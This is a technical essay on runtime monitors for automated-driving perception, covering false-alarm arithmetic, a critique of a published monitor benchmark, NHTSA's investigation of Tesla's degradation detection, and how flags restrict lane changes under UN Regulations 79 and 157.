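The effect of a false-alarm rate depends on whether a "case" is a lane change or a single frame. If 1 per cent of lane changes trigger a false alarm, the car misses one overtaking manoeuvre in a hundred. At 10 frames a second, a false alarm in 1 per cent of frames means 360 wrongly flagged frames an hour. Cheng gives 1 per cent as an example of an unacceptable false-alarm level in automated driving. On the laboratory track, he reduced the rate from 0.62 to 0.125 per cent. In the example above, the same reduction would raise the share of justified flags from 13 to 42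 per cent, if the error rate and the 90 per cent recall stayed the same. Half the flags would be justified at a false-alarm rate of 0.09 per cent. Cheng also found monitors with no false alarms on the track, but they were of little use because they raised very few warnings.

### A benchmark on street images

Salvi and colleagues tested five monitors on BDD100K, the set of American driving images on which the previous section's segmentation networks performed badly. The object detector was YOLOv5x6, a large, publicly available version of YOLOv5. After removing images with undefined labels, they kept 6,127 for training the monitors and 2,626 for validation.

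Each monitor predicts whether the detector will make an error, using a short description of the image (weather, type of road, time of day, brightness, contrast, clearness and whether the image is blurred) and no information from inside the network. The paper's own monitor uses fuzzy rules, which assign an image to typical conditions by degree, so an image can be mostly "clear night in the city". Training produced ten such groups, and the rules linked two of them to unreliable detection. Salvi and colleagues excluded those two from the ODD and report that 87 per cent of the validation images lay inside the remaining ODD. They compared the fuzzy monitor with three standard classifiers and a random number generator.

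In the first test, any missed object counted as an error.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.290 | 0.208 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 |

Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that Naive Bayes and the decision tree improved safety no more than the random generator did. They add that this partly confirms an earlier finding that monitors which check only the input may be no better than chance. The fuzzy monitor raised few false alarms, but it raised few flags of any kind and left nearly all the errors in place.

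The second test counted only hazardous misperceptions, which in this scenario means that the detector fails to report a stopped car in the region ahead. The last two columns below, calculated from the published fractions, give the number of hazardous errors each monitor caught and the average number it would have caught if the same number of flags had been placed at random.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Caught | Expected by chance |
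|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 | 4 of 10 | 4.3 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 | 5 of 13 | 5.1 |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 | 3 of 13 | 5.2 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 | 11 of 13 | 10.1 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 | 0 of 13 | 0.4 |

No monitor in the table did clearly better than chance. The neural network had the highest safety gain, but it achieved this by flagging 77 per cent of all images. A car that acted on its flags would hardly ever overtake. The fuzzy monitor raised 84 flags and caught none of the hazardous errors.

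For hazardous errors, the fuzzy monitor's safety gain is zero and its residual hazard is the highest of the five monitors. Salvi and colleagues nevertheless say in their abstract that it increases safety more than its competitors while maintaining availability, and in their conclusion they call it an effective means of fault tolerance. Its availability cost is low, but a monitor that never raises a flag would have an availability cost of zero and the same safety gain. In their discussion, they also name naive Bayes as the monitor with the highest safety gain in the second test, although the neural network's is more than twice as high.

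They attribute the low gain to the ODD, which already excludes the conditions in which the detector is unreliable and so leaves the monitor little to improve. That is hard to reconcile with the first test, in which the detector missed something in over 40 per cent of the images. The explanation might be right for hazardous errors, but 13 cases are too few to tell. A monitor that catches one hazardous error in five on average would still miss all 13 about 5 per cent of the time.

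The published numbers are also inconsistent with the formulas. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but in the second test they add up to 0.0057 for naive Bayes and the neural network, 0.0049 for the decision tree and the fuzzy monitor, and 0.0038 for the random generator. The evaluation most likely divided by different numbers of images. The fractions become whole numbers of images if the divisor is 2,291 (87 per cent of the validation set) for naive Bayes and the neural network and 2,626 for the others. All four trained monitors then have 13 hazardous errors and 1,088 images with a missed object. The random generator still doesn't fit, with only 10 hazardous errors. These discrepancies are too small to change the overall findings.

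The fuzzy monitor did slightly better than random flagging in the first test: 46 of its 84 flags (55 per cent) fell on images with a missed object, compared with 41 per cent of all validation images. Weather and brightness seem to be of some use in predicting how well the detector works in general, but they are of little use in predicting whether it will miss a particular stopped car.

### When a perfect monitor lets errors through

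Most published tests of monitors mix familiar and unfamiliar images and count how many of the unfamiliar ones the monitor finds, without counting the detector's errors. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin and colleagues examined how misleading this is. They took three collections of small pictures (two of objects and animals, one of house numbers) and combined each with nine unfamiliar sets. Three sets contained classes the network did not know, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial images, which have tiny alterations designed to mislead the network. With two networks, this gave 54 scenarios, in which they compared six monitors.

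They also computed the results of an imaginary monitor that always correctly identifies whether an image comes from the familiar or the unfamiliar set. It scores 100 per cent in the usual kind of test, but less when judged on catching the classifier's errors. In their brightness example, the classifier is 93.7 per cent accurate on the original pictures and 55.2 per cent accurate at level 3. With 10,000 pictures of each kind, the monitor flags all 10,000 bright ones. The classifier got 4,480 of these wrong, so the other 5,520 flags are false alarms. The monitor also accepts all 10,000 originals, including 630 that the classifier got wrong. Its precision is therefore 45 per cent and its recall 88 per cent.

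On the road, unfamiliar images would be much rarer than in this half-and-half mixture. If only 1 image in 1,000 were bright, nearly all errors would occur on ordinary images, and the perfect monitor would catch fewer than 1 per cent of all errors.

Guérin and colleagues conclude from their experiments that very good out-of-distribution results can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by these results does not show which one finds errors best. They see no reason to use out-of-distribution detection as a substitute for error detection when evaluating monitors, since anyone with a labelled data set can run the network and count its errors directly. Their pictures are far simpler than street scenes, and they tested only classifiers, which always have an object to classify. But the same reasoning applies to a detector that misses pedestrians on ordinary streets at noon.

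A manufacturer could also ignore the detector's individual errors, since most are harmless. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Kaur and colleagues (2025) monitor the safety requirement directly. Engineers write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions over time, such as "for the next three seconds, the distance to every other vehicle stays above 2 metres". The monitor predicts trajectories and raises a flag only if they could violate the requirement, so an unfamiliar lorry that drives normally does not trigger one.

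The predictions may be wrong, and Cheng and colleagues describe an earlier method that accounts for this. A network predicts how the current drive will continue up to a fixed horizon, and the program computes the margin by which the predicted drive meets the requirement. The method uses recorded drives to estimate how far off such predictions tend to be. Suppose the predicted margin was at most 2 metres too large in 95 per cent of the recordings. If the predicted margin is now 3 metres, the actual margin is at least 1 metre with 95 per cent probability, so the monitor raises no flag. It would raise one if the predicted margin were 1.5 metres.

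That calculation holds only while the road resembles the recordings. Lin and colleagues therefore use adaptive conformal prediction, which increases the allowance during the drive when predictions turn out worse than expected and reduces it when they turn out better. The guarantee applies to the error rate over a long run, not to any single prediction. To keep the allowance from becoming so large that the monitor flags everything, they also retrain the predictor on new data as it arrives. They report high recall and timely flags in unfamiliar conditions, with a smaller loss of precision, for an F1Tenth model car among fixed obstacles and a race car among moving ones.

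Both case studies differ greatly from motorway driving. The overtaking example also has a more basic problem. If the detector misses the approaching car, the object list contains no car whose trajectory the monitor could predict, so the safety requirement appears to be met by a wide margin. Monitoring the requirement removes many irrelevant flags, but the monitor still needs information about other vehicles that does not depend on the detector alone.

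### What a late flag costs

The formulas for safety gain treat each image separately, so they ignore the delay between an error and its flag.

Part of the delay comes from the tracker. Detectors often lose an object for a frame or two, so a tracker normally keeps the object on the list for a while at an estimated position. In the scenario used by Salvi and colleagues, a car drives towards a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h, and its perception system processes 10 frames a second. The tracker drops the stopped vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. A monitor that compares successive object lists detects nothing unusual during those nine frames, which leaves the car half a second to respond once the vehicle disappears from the list.

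At 80 km/h, a car travels 22.2 metres per second, so it covers 20 metres during nine lost frames. Suppose the car is 45 metres from a stopped vehicle when its detector stops detecting that vehicle, and that the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared on a dry road. If it brakes immediately, it stops after 31 metres, with 14 to spare. If it travels 20 metres before braking, it has only 25 left and hits the stopped vehicle at about 35 km/h. This happens even though the monitor flags the error every time and so has perfect recall.

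The monitor could instead check the detector's raw output and raise a flag at the first frame in which an object is missing. It would then also raise a flag whenever the detector drops an object for a tenth of a second, a gap the tracker is meant to smooth over. The checking can also take time. According to Cheng and colleagues, the performance of PerceMon, a tool that checks rules about how detected objects may change from frame to frame, falls rapidly as the number of objects in a frame rises. Dense traffic would therefore slow it down most.

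### Waiting for several frames

Engineers commonly suppress brief false alarms with a persistence filter, which forwards a flag only after it has lasted several consecutive frames. A looser version requires, for example, three flagged frames out of the last five, so one unflagged frame does not reset the count.

Successive frames are a tenth of a second apart and show nearly the same scene, so their false alarms are not independent. If the reflective tank of a lorry triggers the monitor in one frame, it will very probably do so in the next. The filter is therefore less effective than it would be with independent frames. If frames were independent and the false-alarm rate were 1 per cent per frame, the chance that three given frames all have a false alarm would be 0.01³, or one in a million. The table compares independent frames with frames in which a false alarm is followed by another 90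 per cent of the time.

| Consecutive flags required | Extra delay | Distance at 80 km/h | False alarms, independent frames | False alarms, dependent frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 0 m | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 4.4 m | 0.0001% | 0.81% |
| 5 | 0.4 s | 8.9 m | 0.00000001% | 0.66% |
| 10 | 0.9 s | 20 m | practically zero | 0.39% |

The dependent column is illustrative, since the true figure depends on the monitor and the road, but it shows why filters help less than hoped. A filter removes false alarms caused by flicker and sensor noise, but not those caused by a lasting feature of the scene. It adds its full delay to every real flag, whatever causes the false alarms.

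Missed alarms persist because consecutive frames are similar. If low sun hides the symptom in one frame, it will usually hide it in the next 30. A monitor that misses 10 per cent of errors will therefore miss the same error three times in a row more often than the 1 in 1,000 cases expected if frames were independent. Requiring several flags in a row also lowers recall when the monitor flags an error in some frames but not others. With independent frames and 90 per cent recall, three given frames are all flagged only 73 per cent of the time.

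The dependence between frames also weakens the test evidence. An hour of video at 10 frames a second contains 36,000 frames, but perhaps only a few hundred different vehicles and one position of the sun. A recall of 90 per cent on 1,000 frames with errors is much weaker evidence if those frames come from four approaching cars. Salvi and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate images, but they could not measure persistence or delay as a result.

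### Tesla's degradation detection

The clearest public case of a monitor under investigation for missed and late alarms involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD is a driver assistance system, so the driver has to watch the road throughout. The flag at issue protects people only by warning the driver, and it does not hand the car over to a second system.

In mid-2021 Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone, and introduced a "degradation detection system" meant to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated. On 17 October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles in response to four reported crashes. Its opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), describes the suspected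 defect as a failure of the system's engineering controls to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA closed that evaluation and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The closing document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), shifts the focus from the car's behaviour in poor visibility to the monitor itself. The suspected defect is now that the degradation detection system fails to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately. According to a Bloomberg report in Transport Topics, the upgrade could give NHTSA the basis for seeking a recall.

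By then NHTSA had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and had yet to analyse six newer incidents. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system had not detected common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or had given no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency names glare and airborne obscurants, which would include dust and fog. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, where the system either did not detect the impaired view or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of those, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so perception failed in the same crashes as its monitor.

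Tesla submitted its report on the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Tesla's analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Tesla also said publicly, including on an earnings call in April 2025, that a technique it calls "direct photon counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. In March 2026 NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it, and was also concerned about the updated version.

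These documents show that alarms were missed or late, but not how often. NHTSA starts from crashes, so it does not see the drives on which an alert came in time and the driver took over. It also does not report how often drivers received unnecessary alerts. Without those numbers, nobody outside Tesla can calculate how much the monitor improves safety or reduces the system's availability. The crash count is also uncertain, because Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that, in NHTSA's view, could have led to under-reporting.

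On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla further questions, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), about FSD's potential failure to alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond". The engineering analysis was still open after a crash on 13 October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). In that crash, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that FSD was on and that he or she had been asleep. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active or established that poor visibility played any part. If the driver's account is right, a visual warning would not have helped however early it came, and an audible one would first have had to wake the driver.

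## Restricting manoeuvres: how a flag can rule out overtaking

Tesla's degradation alert can only warn a driver, but in an automated driving system a flag has to change what the planner does. Ruling out overtaking is a fairly mild change. Keeping wider margins would be milder, but it does not help when the car has lost its information about a whole lane.

### What each manoeuvre needs from perception

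To follow the lorry, the car must know where its own lane runs, how far away the lorry is and how fast it is going. To overtake, it must also know that the left lane is free alongside and that no fast vehicle is coming up from behind. The needs change again during the manoeuvre:

| Phase | Road ahead | Left lane alongside | Left lane far behind | Right lane alongside and behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
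| Follow the lorry | Needed | Useful, for vehicles cutting in | Not needed | Not needed |
| Pull out | Needed | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Pass the lorry | Needed | The car is in it | Not needed | Needed |
| Return to the right lane | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), which covers automated lane keeping, makes a similar distinction. Every such system must observe its own lane and the neighbouring lanes ahead, and the space alongside the car. Only a system that changes lanes must also observe the traffic behind it, to a width of at least 9 metres on each side.

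Engineers draw these dependencies as a graph in which each capability points to the capabilities it relies on. "Change to the left lane" might rely on "judge the gap behind", which relies on "detect vehicles behind" and "estimate their speed", and these rely on the rear camera and radar. *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes Andreas Reschka's proposal to draw a separate graph for each manoeuvre, on the assumption that each needs different capabilities. The graph for following the lorry doesn't include the rear camera, so a problem with that camera cannot affect it.

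*Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (2017) uses the term "skill graph" for a graph drawn during development that shows only the dependencies between its nodes. While the car drives, an ability graph adds a current performance level to every node, based on measurements and on the requirements set during development. The 2017 paper corrects an earlier translation that had swapped the two names, but *How to Drive* (2024) still uses them the other way round.

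A missing arrow in such a graph is dangerous because the planner then keeps a manoeuvre it should have ruled out. Jatzkowski, Menzel and colleagues (2021), in *A Knowledge-based Approach for the Automatic Construction of Skill Graphs*, warn that experts draw the graphs by hand with little guidance, and that errors are especially likely when the intended ODD changes. They propose storing the experts' knowledge in a database and generating the graphs from it, so that every change to the ODD reaches every graph. This removes inconsistencies, but the database will still lack any dependency that no expert thought of. According to *How to Drive*, nobody has yet produced an ability graph that covers everything a vehicle needs on public roads.

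### From the flag to a shorter list of options

Suppose the sun is low behind the car and shines into the rear camera. The restriction then works as follows:

1. The monitor raises a flag for the part of the image that shows the left lane.
2. The system lowers the performance level of "detect vehicles behind", unless the radar can make up for the loss.
3. It follows the arrows up to the manoeuvres. Changing to the left lane now falls below its required level, while following the lorry is unaffected.
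4. The planner receives a list of options without the left lane change and picks the best of the rest.
5. Once the flag has stayed clear for long enough, the system puts the lane change back on the list.

A flag rules out overtaking only if it removes the manoeuvre from the planner's options. If it just adds a penalty, a planner that weighs risk against time saved might still pull out to pass a lorry that is slow enough.

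The second and third steps need a number, because the required level depends on the situation. For a lane change, that number is the distance at which the car can reliably detect approaching traffic.

### How far behind the car must see

United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) gives a formula for that distance. The formula applies to a driver assistance function in which the driver starts the lane change with the indicator and keeps holding the wheel. A lane change is critical if an approaching vehicle would have to brake harder than 3 m/s² to stay at least one second's travel behind the car that pulls out. If v is the speed of that car and d is how much faster the other vehicle is approaching, the critical distance is

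S = d × 0.4 s + d² / (2 × 3 m/s²) + v × 1 s

The first term is the distance the approaching vehicle gains during the 0.4 seconds before it starts to brake. The second is the distance it gains while braking to the other car's speed, and the third is the gap that must remain. At 80 km/h, v is 22.2 metres per second. For a vehicle approaching at 130 km/h, d is 13.9 metres per second, and the three terms are 5.6, 32.2 and 22.2 metres. The car therefore needs a clear view of about 60 metres behind it.

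The low sun cuts the distance at which the car can rely on its detector to 40 metres. Subtracting the 22.2-metre gap leaves 17.8 metres for the first two terms. Solving 0.4d + d²/6 = 17.8 gives d = 9.2 metres per second, or 33 km/h. The car can therefore allow for traffic travelling at up to about 113 km/h, but a vehicle doing 130 km/h might be just beyond the detector's reliable range. The system rules out the lane change, and the car stays behind the lorry.

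The regulation applies the same reasoning in its approval rules. The manufacturer must declare a rearward range of at least 55 metres, and rearranging the formula gives the minimum speed for changing lanes with that range. With 55 metres the minimum is about 85 km/h, so the car normally may not pull out from behind a lorry travelling at 80 km/h. With 60 metres it is just under 80 km/h. The car may change lanes below the minimum speed if it has detected a vehicle in the other lane within its declared range and the formula shows that there is enough room.

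Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that drive by themselves, goes further. If the system detects no vehicle in the left lane, it must still assume that one is approaching at the edge of the system's actual rearward detection range, travelling at the speed limit plus 30 km/h or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. The table gives the range needed on a motorway with a limit of 130 km/h.

| Speed of the car pulling out | Range needed for traffic at 130 km/h | Range needed under Regulation 157 (160 km/h) |
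|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 125 m | 210 m |
| 60 km/h | 87 m | 156 m |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 113 m |
| 100 km/h | 43 m | 81 m |
| 120 km/h | 36 m | 58 m |

Behind the lorry, the automated car needs 113 metres, while the driver assistance function needs 60. Even 113 metres is too little on a road without a speed limit, where a vehicle at 200 km/h would require 221 metres. This helps explain why a later supplement, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, restricts the roads on which the system may change lanes.

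The imaginary vehicle is useful because any loss of range automatically brings it closer and makes the lane change harder to justify. But it accounts only for vehicles beyond the range. If the stated range is 113 metres and the detector misses a real car at 40 metres, the imaginary vehicle stays at 113 metres and the calculation still permits the lane change. The real car would then have to brake at 7.9 m/s² to keep the one-second gap, which is close to full braking on a dry road. Braking at 2.8 m/s² would be enough to avoid contact, provided its driver reacts within 0.4 seconds. A monitor can help by lowering the stated range when there is reason to doubt the detector.

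The flag contains no distance, so engineers have to supply the 40 metres. During development, they could record approaching traffic in low sun and measure how far away the detector still finds vehicles while the flag is up. Closer vehicles should be easier to find, since a car that is 20 pixels wide at 100 metres is 50 pixels wide at 40. The measurement should include small vehicles. Regulation No. 79 prescribes a motorcycle for its range test, which the German expert described as the worst case, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. If the scene is so unfamiliar that no recordings resemble it, the only defensible range is zero, which rules out the lane change at any speed.

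In a February 2020 proposal, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020), industry objected that the formula is too strict, ignores how vehicles actually move and requires gaps that never occur in some traffic. The proposal cited cars already on the road under EU exemptions, which it described as safe, and asked that manufacturers be allowed to use their own formula if they kept to the safety principle. The objection has some force. A car that accelerates to 100 km/h as it pulls out needs a smaller gap than the formula requires at 80 km/h, and Regulation No. 157 does require the assessment to consider the car's own acceleration. However, a shorter gap also leaves less margin if a detector's range is shorter than expected.

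### What the rules require of a blocked sensor

Regulation No. 79 requires the system to detect when dirt, ice or snow has blinded a sensor, and then to block lane changes. After each engine start, the system must also block lane changes until it has detected a moving object beyond its declared rearward range at least once, which confirms that its sensors reach far enough.

Regulation No. 157 forbids a lane change when a failure limits the system's ability to perform it safely. Low sun, which isn't a failure in this sense, comes under provisions that require the system to check its detection range continuously and compensate for environmental conditions that reduce it. Under another clause, a single perception malfunction without a failure should not lead to a hazardous event. To count under these rules, an out-of-distribution flag will probably have to be expressed as a reduced detection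 range.

### Shrinking the ODD while driving

*An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction* (Colwell, Phan and colleagues, 2018) applies restriction to the whole ODD, not only to manoeuvres such as lane changes. Colwell's University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, explains that the car keeps a representation of its ODD in software and modifies it to match what the system can currently do. When the car loses a capability, it enters a degraded operation mode, and the part of the ODD in which it can still drive safely is called its restricted operational domain.

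The car without a rear view might have a restricted domain that still includes the dry motorway but excludes any stretch where it must change lanes. It can drive on for an hour under that restriction. But if its lane closes in two kilometres, it is about to leave the restricted domain, even though it is well inside the original ODD, and it has to prepare a fallback. Colwell calls responses that depend on the situation in this way context-appropriate, and he aims to preserve as much functionality as possible after a failure.

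Colwell implemented the design as a proof of concept on Waterloo's automated research vehicle. He also wrote a tool that extracts the architecture of software built with ROS, a widely used framework for robots, and used it to guide the integration. Such a tool helps because engineers can derive the right restriction only if they know which other components use the lost component.

Restricting the domain in response to a monitor's flag instead of a failure creates two difficulties. First, a self-test usually shows clearly whether a connector is loose, whereas most of a monitor's flags may be false alarms, so the domain would shrink and grow far more often. Second, there are many combinations to cover, since ten capabilities that are each either available or lost give 1,024 possible states. Engineers could instead define one restriction for each lost capability and apply all the relevant ones,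 but this fails where components back each other up. For example, the car may be able to change lanes without the rear camera or without the rear radar, but not if both are lost.

In *Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, Mut, Sauter and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center criticise the ordinary ODD because it has no intermediate state for an impaired system, which can only be inside or outside it. In their example, a car with a partly damaged brake looks for new parameters under which it can still drive safely, such as a lower maximum speed or a larger distance to other vehicles. It resorts to a minimal risk manoeuvre only if it finds none. If the damage reduced braking from 8 to 5 m/s², for instance, the car would have to slow from 80 to 63 km/h to keep the same braking distance.

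Slides by Mut also distinguish what the system can do from what the ODD demands of it. In one example, the system functions safely with braking forces of up to 3 kilonewtons, while the ODD extends only to 2. A loss that left 2.5 kilonewtons would need no restriction. Likewise, a car that can normally see 150 metres behind it and needs 113 to overtake can still do so after losing nearly a quarter of its range.

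Mut and colleagues argue that an adaptive ODD makes driving safer because the car does not have to stop in a dangerous place. This is plausible for a brake whose remaining force the car can measure, but less certain for perception, where the car has to estimate how well it can still perceive using the same sensors that are in doubt.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) discusses Philip Koopman's micro-ODDs among related work. Micro-ODDs divide the operating space into small domains in advance. One could be "dry motorway with low sun behind the car", with left lane changes excluded. The safety argument within each domain becomes simpler, but it depends on the car correctly recognising which domain it is in. An ODD check that measures the sun's position can help with that, but an out-of-distribution flag cannot,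 because it only indicates that the scene may not fit any of the prepared domains.

Restrictions can also begin before the car reaches a limit. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, cite Jiang and colleagues (2024), who connect ODD monitoring to degraded driving, and explain that such monitors can trigger a restriction while normal performance is still safe. At dusk, the car might stop overtaking first, then slow down, and hand over only when the light reaches the limit of its ODD. This approach suits gradual changes that a sensor can measure, but a network's errors often come without such a warning.

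The vocabulary for these restrictions comes from functional safety. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines a system as "fail-degraded" if it has a fault and still works safely at below its normal performance. That describes a car that stays behind the lorry because its rear camera is broken. If the camera works but has the sun in its lens, the car behaves the same way but has no fault, so the definition doesn't strictly cover it.

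### A flag that flickers

If the system allowed lane changes again at the first clear frame, a flickering flag would switch overtaking on and off several times a second, and the planner might start to pull out while the flag was briefly clear. A simple remedy is to apply the restriction at once and lift it only after the flag has stayed clear for a set time. Unlike the persistence filter, this does not delay the response to a justified alarm.

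False alarms make overtaking available less often. The table shows how often it would be available at 10 frames a second if there were no real errors and 1 per cent of frames contained a false alarm. The last column again assumes that 90 per cent of false alarms are followed by another in the next frame.

| Time the flag must stay clear | Available, independent frames | Available, dependent frames |
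|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 61% | 94% |
| 10 s | 37% | 90% |
| 30 s | 5% | 73% |

Dependence between frames made the persistence filter less effective, but it helps here because the same number of false alarms occurs in fewer, longer bursts, and each burst starts the waiting time only once. A monitor whose false alarms were independent from frame to frame would be nearly useless with a waiting time of 30 seconds.

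A cleared flag is also weak evidence that the car's perception has recovered, because the monitor may have stopped detecting a problem that is still there. The start-up rule in Regulation 79 suggests a stronger condition. The system could allow lane changes again only after it has detected a vehicle far enough behind, and perhaps confirmed it by radar. On an empty road the car would then stay behind the lorry for a long time, but with little consequence beyond a few minutes' delay. The car can test some other capabilities itself. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) mentions a proposal by Koopman and colleagues for occasional "self-characterization" manoeuvres, which check what a vehicle can still do. Braking gently could test a brake in this way, but the car cannot test its detection of fast traffic from behind unless such traffic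 is there.

Flicker in the detector itself can also increase the gap needed to change lanes. Under Regulation No. 157, the approaching driver's assumed delay is 0.4 seconds only if the automated car detected the full width of the approaching vehicle for at least a second while moving towards the lane marking. Otherwise the delay is 1.4 seconds. If the automated car is travelling at 80 km/h and the approaching vehicle at 130 km/h, the longer delay increases the required gap from 60 to 74 metres.

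### A flag that arrives halfway through

Under Regulation No. 79, the front tyre may not touch the lane marking until at least 3 seconds after the driver has switched on the indicator. Until then, the system must cancel the lane change if the situation becomes critical or it reaches its limits. A car that is 100 metres behind and 50 km/h faster when the indicator comes on is 58 metres behind three seconds later, just inside the critical distance of 60 metres. If the monitor raises a flag during these seconds, the vehicle loses only the chance to overtake.

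After that, cancelling can be more dangerous than continuing. Regulation No. 157 allows the system to abandon a lane change it has begun and steer back if traffic permits, and requires the car to end up in a single lane. Going back is probably right in the first second or so, while the space behind the lorry is still free. But if the flag covers the whole rear camera, the car can no longer see whether another vehicle has moved into that space.

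Once the car is alongside the lorry, it can't move back into the right lane. At 100 km/h, it gains 5.6 metres on the lorry every second. Getting from 30 metres behind to 30 metres in front, including the length of both vehicles, takes about 15 seconds. For most of that time the car no longer needs the view far behind it, as the first table shows. A flag on that view should therefore stop the planner from beginning another lane change, but should not make the car brake in the left lane, because braking would bring an unseen vehicle closer. Reschka's rule of one graph per manoeuvre is too coarse for this, because overtaking needs a separate set of dependencies for each phase.

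A flag on the front camera is worse because every phase of overtaking requires a view of the road ahead. The car can rely briefly on what it saw before the flag. If it saw 100 metres of clear road and nothing moves into that space, it will cover the distance in 3.6 seconds at 100 km/h. After that, restricting manoeuvres is not enough and the car needs a fallback.

### A restriction that makes the car too slow

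Regulation No. 157 limits a car's speed according to how far ahead its sensors can detect. A system needs a forward range of 150 metres to drive at 130 km/h, 60 metres for 80 km/h and 46 metres for 60 km/h, and it must reduce its maximum speed when its actual range shrinks. If a flag on the front camera cut the proven range to 46 metres, the car would have to slow to 60 km/h. Lorries travelling at 80 km/h would then approach from behind 20 km/h faster than the car, and cars travelling at 130 km/h would approach 70 km/h faster.

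Slowing down also makes it harder to pull out and overtake. A car that can see 80 metres behind it can pull out at 80 km/h in front of traffic travelling at 130 km/h, because it needs only 60 metres. At 60 km/h it needs 87 metres and has to stay in its lane. The speed restriction has then ruled out a manoeuvre that the rear camera alone would have allowed. The car also loses this option behind a very slow vehicle, where staying behind is most dangerous, because at 40 km/h it needs 125 metres.

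Engineers therefore can't choose each restriction separately. They need to check the combined result against the surrounding traffic and set a minimum speed for continuing on a free-flowing motorway. Below that speed, the car is better off with a fallback if it can reach a safer place than its current lane. The minimum has to depend on the speed of the surrounding traffic, because driving at 60 km/h is harmless in a traffic jam.

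### One flag for the whole image

This assumes that the flag points to a particular capability. Many monitors produce a single result per frame, which does not show what manoeuvre is affected. If the system then restricts every manoeuvre, it loses availability for no reason, but if it restricts only overtaking, it may carry on following a lorry that it no longer detects properly.

This matters little for the rear camera, because the car can still follow the lorry. The objection is much stronger for the front camera. Its image contains the lorry, the lane markings, the left lane and the sky, so a single flag would affect every manoeuvre.

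Regional flags are one reply. Ferreira and Fallahi point out that a capability can be available overall and still be insufficient in one region around the vehicle. They test a design twice, once for the whole system and once for each region, and reject it if it fails either test. For sensors that overlap, they combine the contributions q₁, q₂ and so on as

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) …

Suppose a car has a front camera with a contribution of 0.9, a rear camera with 0.8 and a rear radar with 0.5. Together they score 0.99, and the two rear sensors score 0.90 for the region behind. If glare reduces the rear camera's contribution to 0.16, the overall score is still 0.96, but the score for the region behind falls to 0.58. If both scores must reach 0.8, only the one for the region behind fails. Ferreira and Fallahi stress that these scores are not probabilities and that the formula leaves out causes that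 affect several sensors together. They use it to compare vehicle designs on invented data, so using it in a moving car is still only an idea.

Regional flags can raise more false alarms with each added region, and a region that looks normal may still contain a car the detector has missed. Dividing the image is therefore most worthwhile at the front, where it can let the vehicle keep following the lorry when only the left lane is in doubt. At the rear, one flag for the whole camera may be enough.

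## Error-resilient planning: driving safely on imperfect perception

When a monitor flags the left lane, the car behind the lorry can give up overtaking, but it still has to keep a safe distance from the lorry. Its measurement of that distance is never exact. If the car measures 52 metres, the true distance might be 49, and the planner must still choose a speed. Error-resilient planning keeps the car safe as long as perception errors stay within a stated bound, such as 3 metres.

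### Safe in every possible world

An ordinary planner receives one description of the road and treats it as true. An error-resilient planner receives a set of descriptions, or possible worlds, and may take an action only if it is safe in all of them. If Safe(s) is the set of actions that are safe in world s, and W is the set of possible worlds, then the permitted actions are

Safe(W) = ⋂ Safe(s), over all worlds s in W

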